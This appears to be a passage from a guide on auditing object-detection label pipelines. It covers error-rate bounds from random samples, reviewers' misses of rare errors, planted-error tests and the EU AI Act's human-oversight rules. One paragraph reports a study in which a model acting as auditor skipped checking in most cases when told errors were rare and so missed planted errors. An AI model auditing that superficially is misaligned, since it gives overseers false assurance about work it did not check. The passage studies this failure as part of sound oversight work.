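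### Auditing what nobody was asked to check

A random sample is also the only direct way to find errors the model made with high confidence. The team draws the sample from predictions the pipeline accepted without review and has people judge each case without seeing the model's score. Where possible, the team should hide the prediction too, since people tend to confirm what they are shown.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean audit at 95% confidence:

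p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Finding no errors in 300 checks therefore supports the claim that the error rate is under 1%, and finding none in 3,000 supports the claim that it is under 0.1%. One error in 300 checks raises the upper limit to 1.6%, and three errors raise it to 2.6%. In the example above, the pipeline accepts 8,500 items a month without review, so a 1% error rate would mean 85 errors a month.

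The limit applies to the average error rate across the whole sample. If only 6 of the 300 boxes are trams and all 6 are right, the error rate for trams could still be as high as 39%. A team that cares about trams has to sample them separately. It should also spread the sample over many photographs.

The formula also assumes that the auditor catches every error. If auditors catch only a share s of the errors, the limit becomes 3/(s × n). *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. With a catch rate of one third, 300 clean checks would support only a limit of 3%.

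Checking accepted boxes cannot reveal objects that have no box, so the auditor has to search whole photographs. *From Process to Evidence (2026)* makes the same point about legal drafting, where a reviewer can look up a citation to see whether it is real but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. Penquitt and colleagues checked their own new labels by having experts search 600 random images from each of three collections and all 500 validation images of Cityscapes. On Cityscapes, the original labels had missed 11.1% of visible objects and the new ones 3.8%. Only one expert searched each image, so these figures leave out any objects that the expert overlooked.

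### Misses when errors are rare

Auditing a good detector means searching for rare errors, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Targets are even rarer in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, where Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put the rate well below 1% in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

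Another reason to re-measure reviewers after a model update is that a better detector leaves fewer errors to find, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of them than they did at launch. For the same reason, a pilot in which half the boxes are wrong will overstate how well reviewers do when only 1% are wrong.

Adding reviewers does not always reduce misses. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students classified blood cells. When 10% of the cells were blasts, individuals missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven appeared to miss slightly more. If each person is right with probability p and errs independently, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is below p whenever p is below one half. For example, three people who each miss 60% of targets will miss about 65% by majority vote.

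Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed the misses to lapses of attention, which would favour shorter sessions. Other researchers attribute them to expectations, which would favour changing what reviewers expect to see. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes earlier experiments with the opposite bias, in which people became more willing to report a target when targets were rare. According to that paper, the direction of the bias can depend on whether people are told after each answer if they were right. A team should therefore measure its own reviewers' misses and false alarms instead of assuming which way they are biased.

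AI assistance changes which rare targets people miss. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, had 152 people without medical expertise search mammograms, 10% of which contained a cancer. A message beside the image correctly flagged two-thirds of the cancers and wrongly flagged a third of the healthy images. Overall, people missed a larger share of the unflagged cancers than of the flagged ones. The gap was larger when every image carried a message, which meant that unflagged cancers were labelled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". People missed the fewest cancers when flagged images were labelled "Cancer Present" and the rest had no message. No group worked without messages, so the experiment cannot show how many cancers people would have missed unaided. Its results still suggest that an interface should avoid telling reviewers that an item is fine.

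A model that replaces the human auditor may also check too little. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written summaries of company accounts and could look up the original figures. When told that the error rate was 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four cases. In a separate test on drafts with planted errors, it caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A team that uses a model as an auditor should set the number of checks itself rather than leave it to the model.

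One remedy for human auditors is to mix the audit items, unmarked, into the ordinary review queue. Suppose 1% of 300 audited predictions and 40% of 700 routed ones are wrong. An auditor who sees only the audit items will find 3 errors among 300 items, while one who sees the mixed queue will encounter 283 among 1,000. Mixing also prevents reviewers from guessing which items the model was confident about.

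Epping and colleagues tested two other remedies. In their app, a third of the images had known answers, and people learned after each of these whether they had been right. When half of these feedback images showed blasts, compared with 20% of the other images, people missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms. The researchers also asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and corrected them, first for each person and then for the crowd's average. Before the second correction, about 75% of the images with an average probability between 29% and 43% showed blasts. Shifting the averages upwards reduced the miss rate to about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

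### Planted errors and correction rates

The share of predictions that reviewers correct is a cheap warning sign, but it is ambiguous. If it falls from 6% to 3%, the detector may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking. Planting known errors in the queue separates the two, because

error rate ≈ correction rate / share of planted errors caught

For example, reviewers might correct 6% of a detector's outputs before a change and 3% after it. If they caught 75% of planted errors both times, the detector's error rate has halved from 8% to 4%, but if their catch rate has fallen to 37.5%, the error rate is still 8%. Both estimates assume that the corrections are right and that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. With only 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so monthly figures for one reviewer will vary widely.

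Airports already test screeners as they work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners who find one are told immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

Planted targets can also improve the search itself. Becker and colleagues had students look for rare letters among similar ones and added trials that always contained a target and ended by showing where it was. In one experiment, this raised the detection rate for real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that people looked earlier at items resembling the target that appeared most often in the added trials, but did not inspect more items. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a target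 that never appeared in the added trials.

Planted errors should cover every kind of mistake that matters, including missing objects, which the team can plant by deleting their boxes. Reviewers who see only shifted box edges may get better at catching those but no better at noticing missing objects, and the catch rate will then be a poor measure of how often they notice missing objects. The team also has to restore the correct labels afterwards, or the next detector will learn from the planted errors.

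### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

For some pipelines, effective human oversight will become a legal duty. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the Act's rule for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes certain uses in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers, the organisations that supply such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

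- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

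These duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists Article 14 among the postponed parts of the Act. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

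Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that the Act requires only awareness of automation bias and does not regulate the bias itself. They also argue that its focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. They want technical standards to draw on research and to hold the organisations that use the systems responsible too. The experiments support their doubt that awareness is enough. Repeated warnings did not stop the fact-checkers from over-relying on the model's verdicts, and most participants in the heart-sound study failed to notice even a complete breakdown. An organisation that wants its reviewers to detect "unexpected performance" will have to give them audit results, because the cases they review are unlikely to reveal it.

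Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. A detector that learns from bounding boxes it proposed itself carries that risk even if the team retrains it only between releases.
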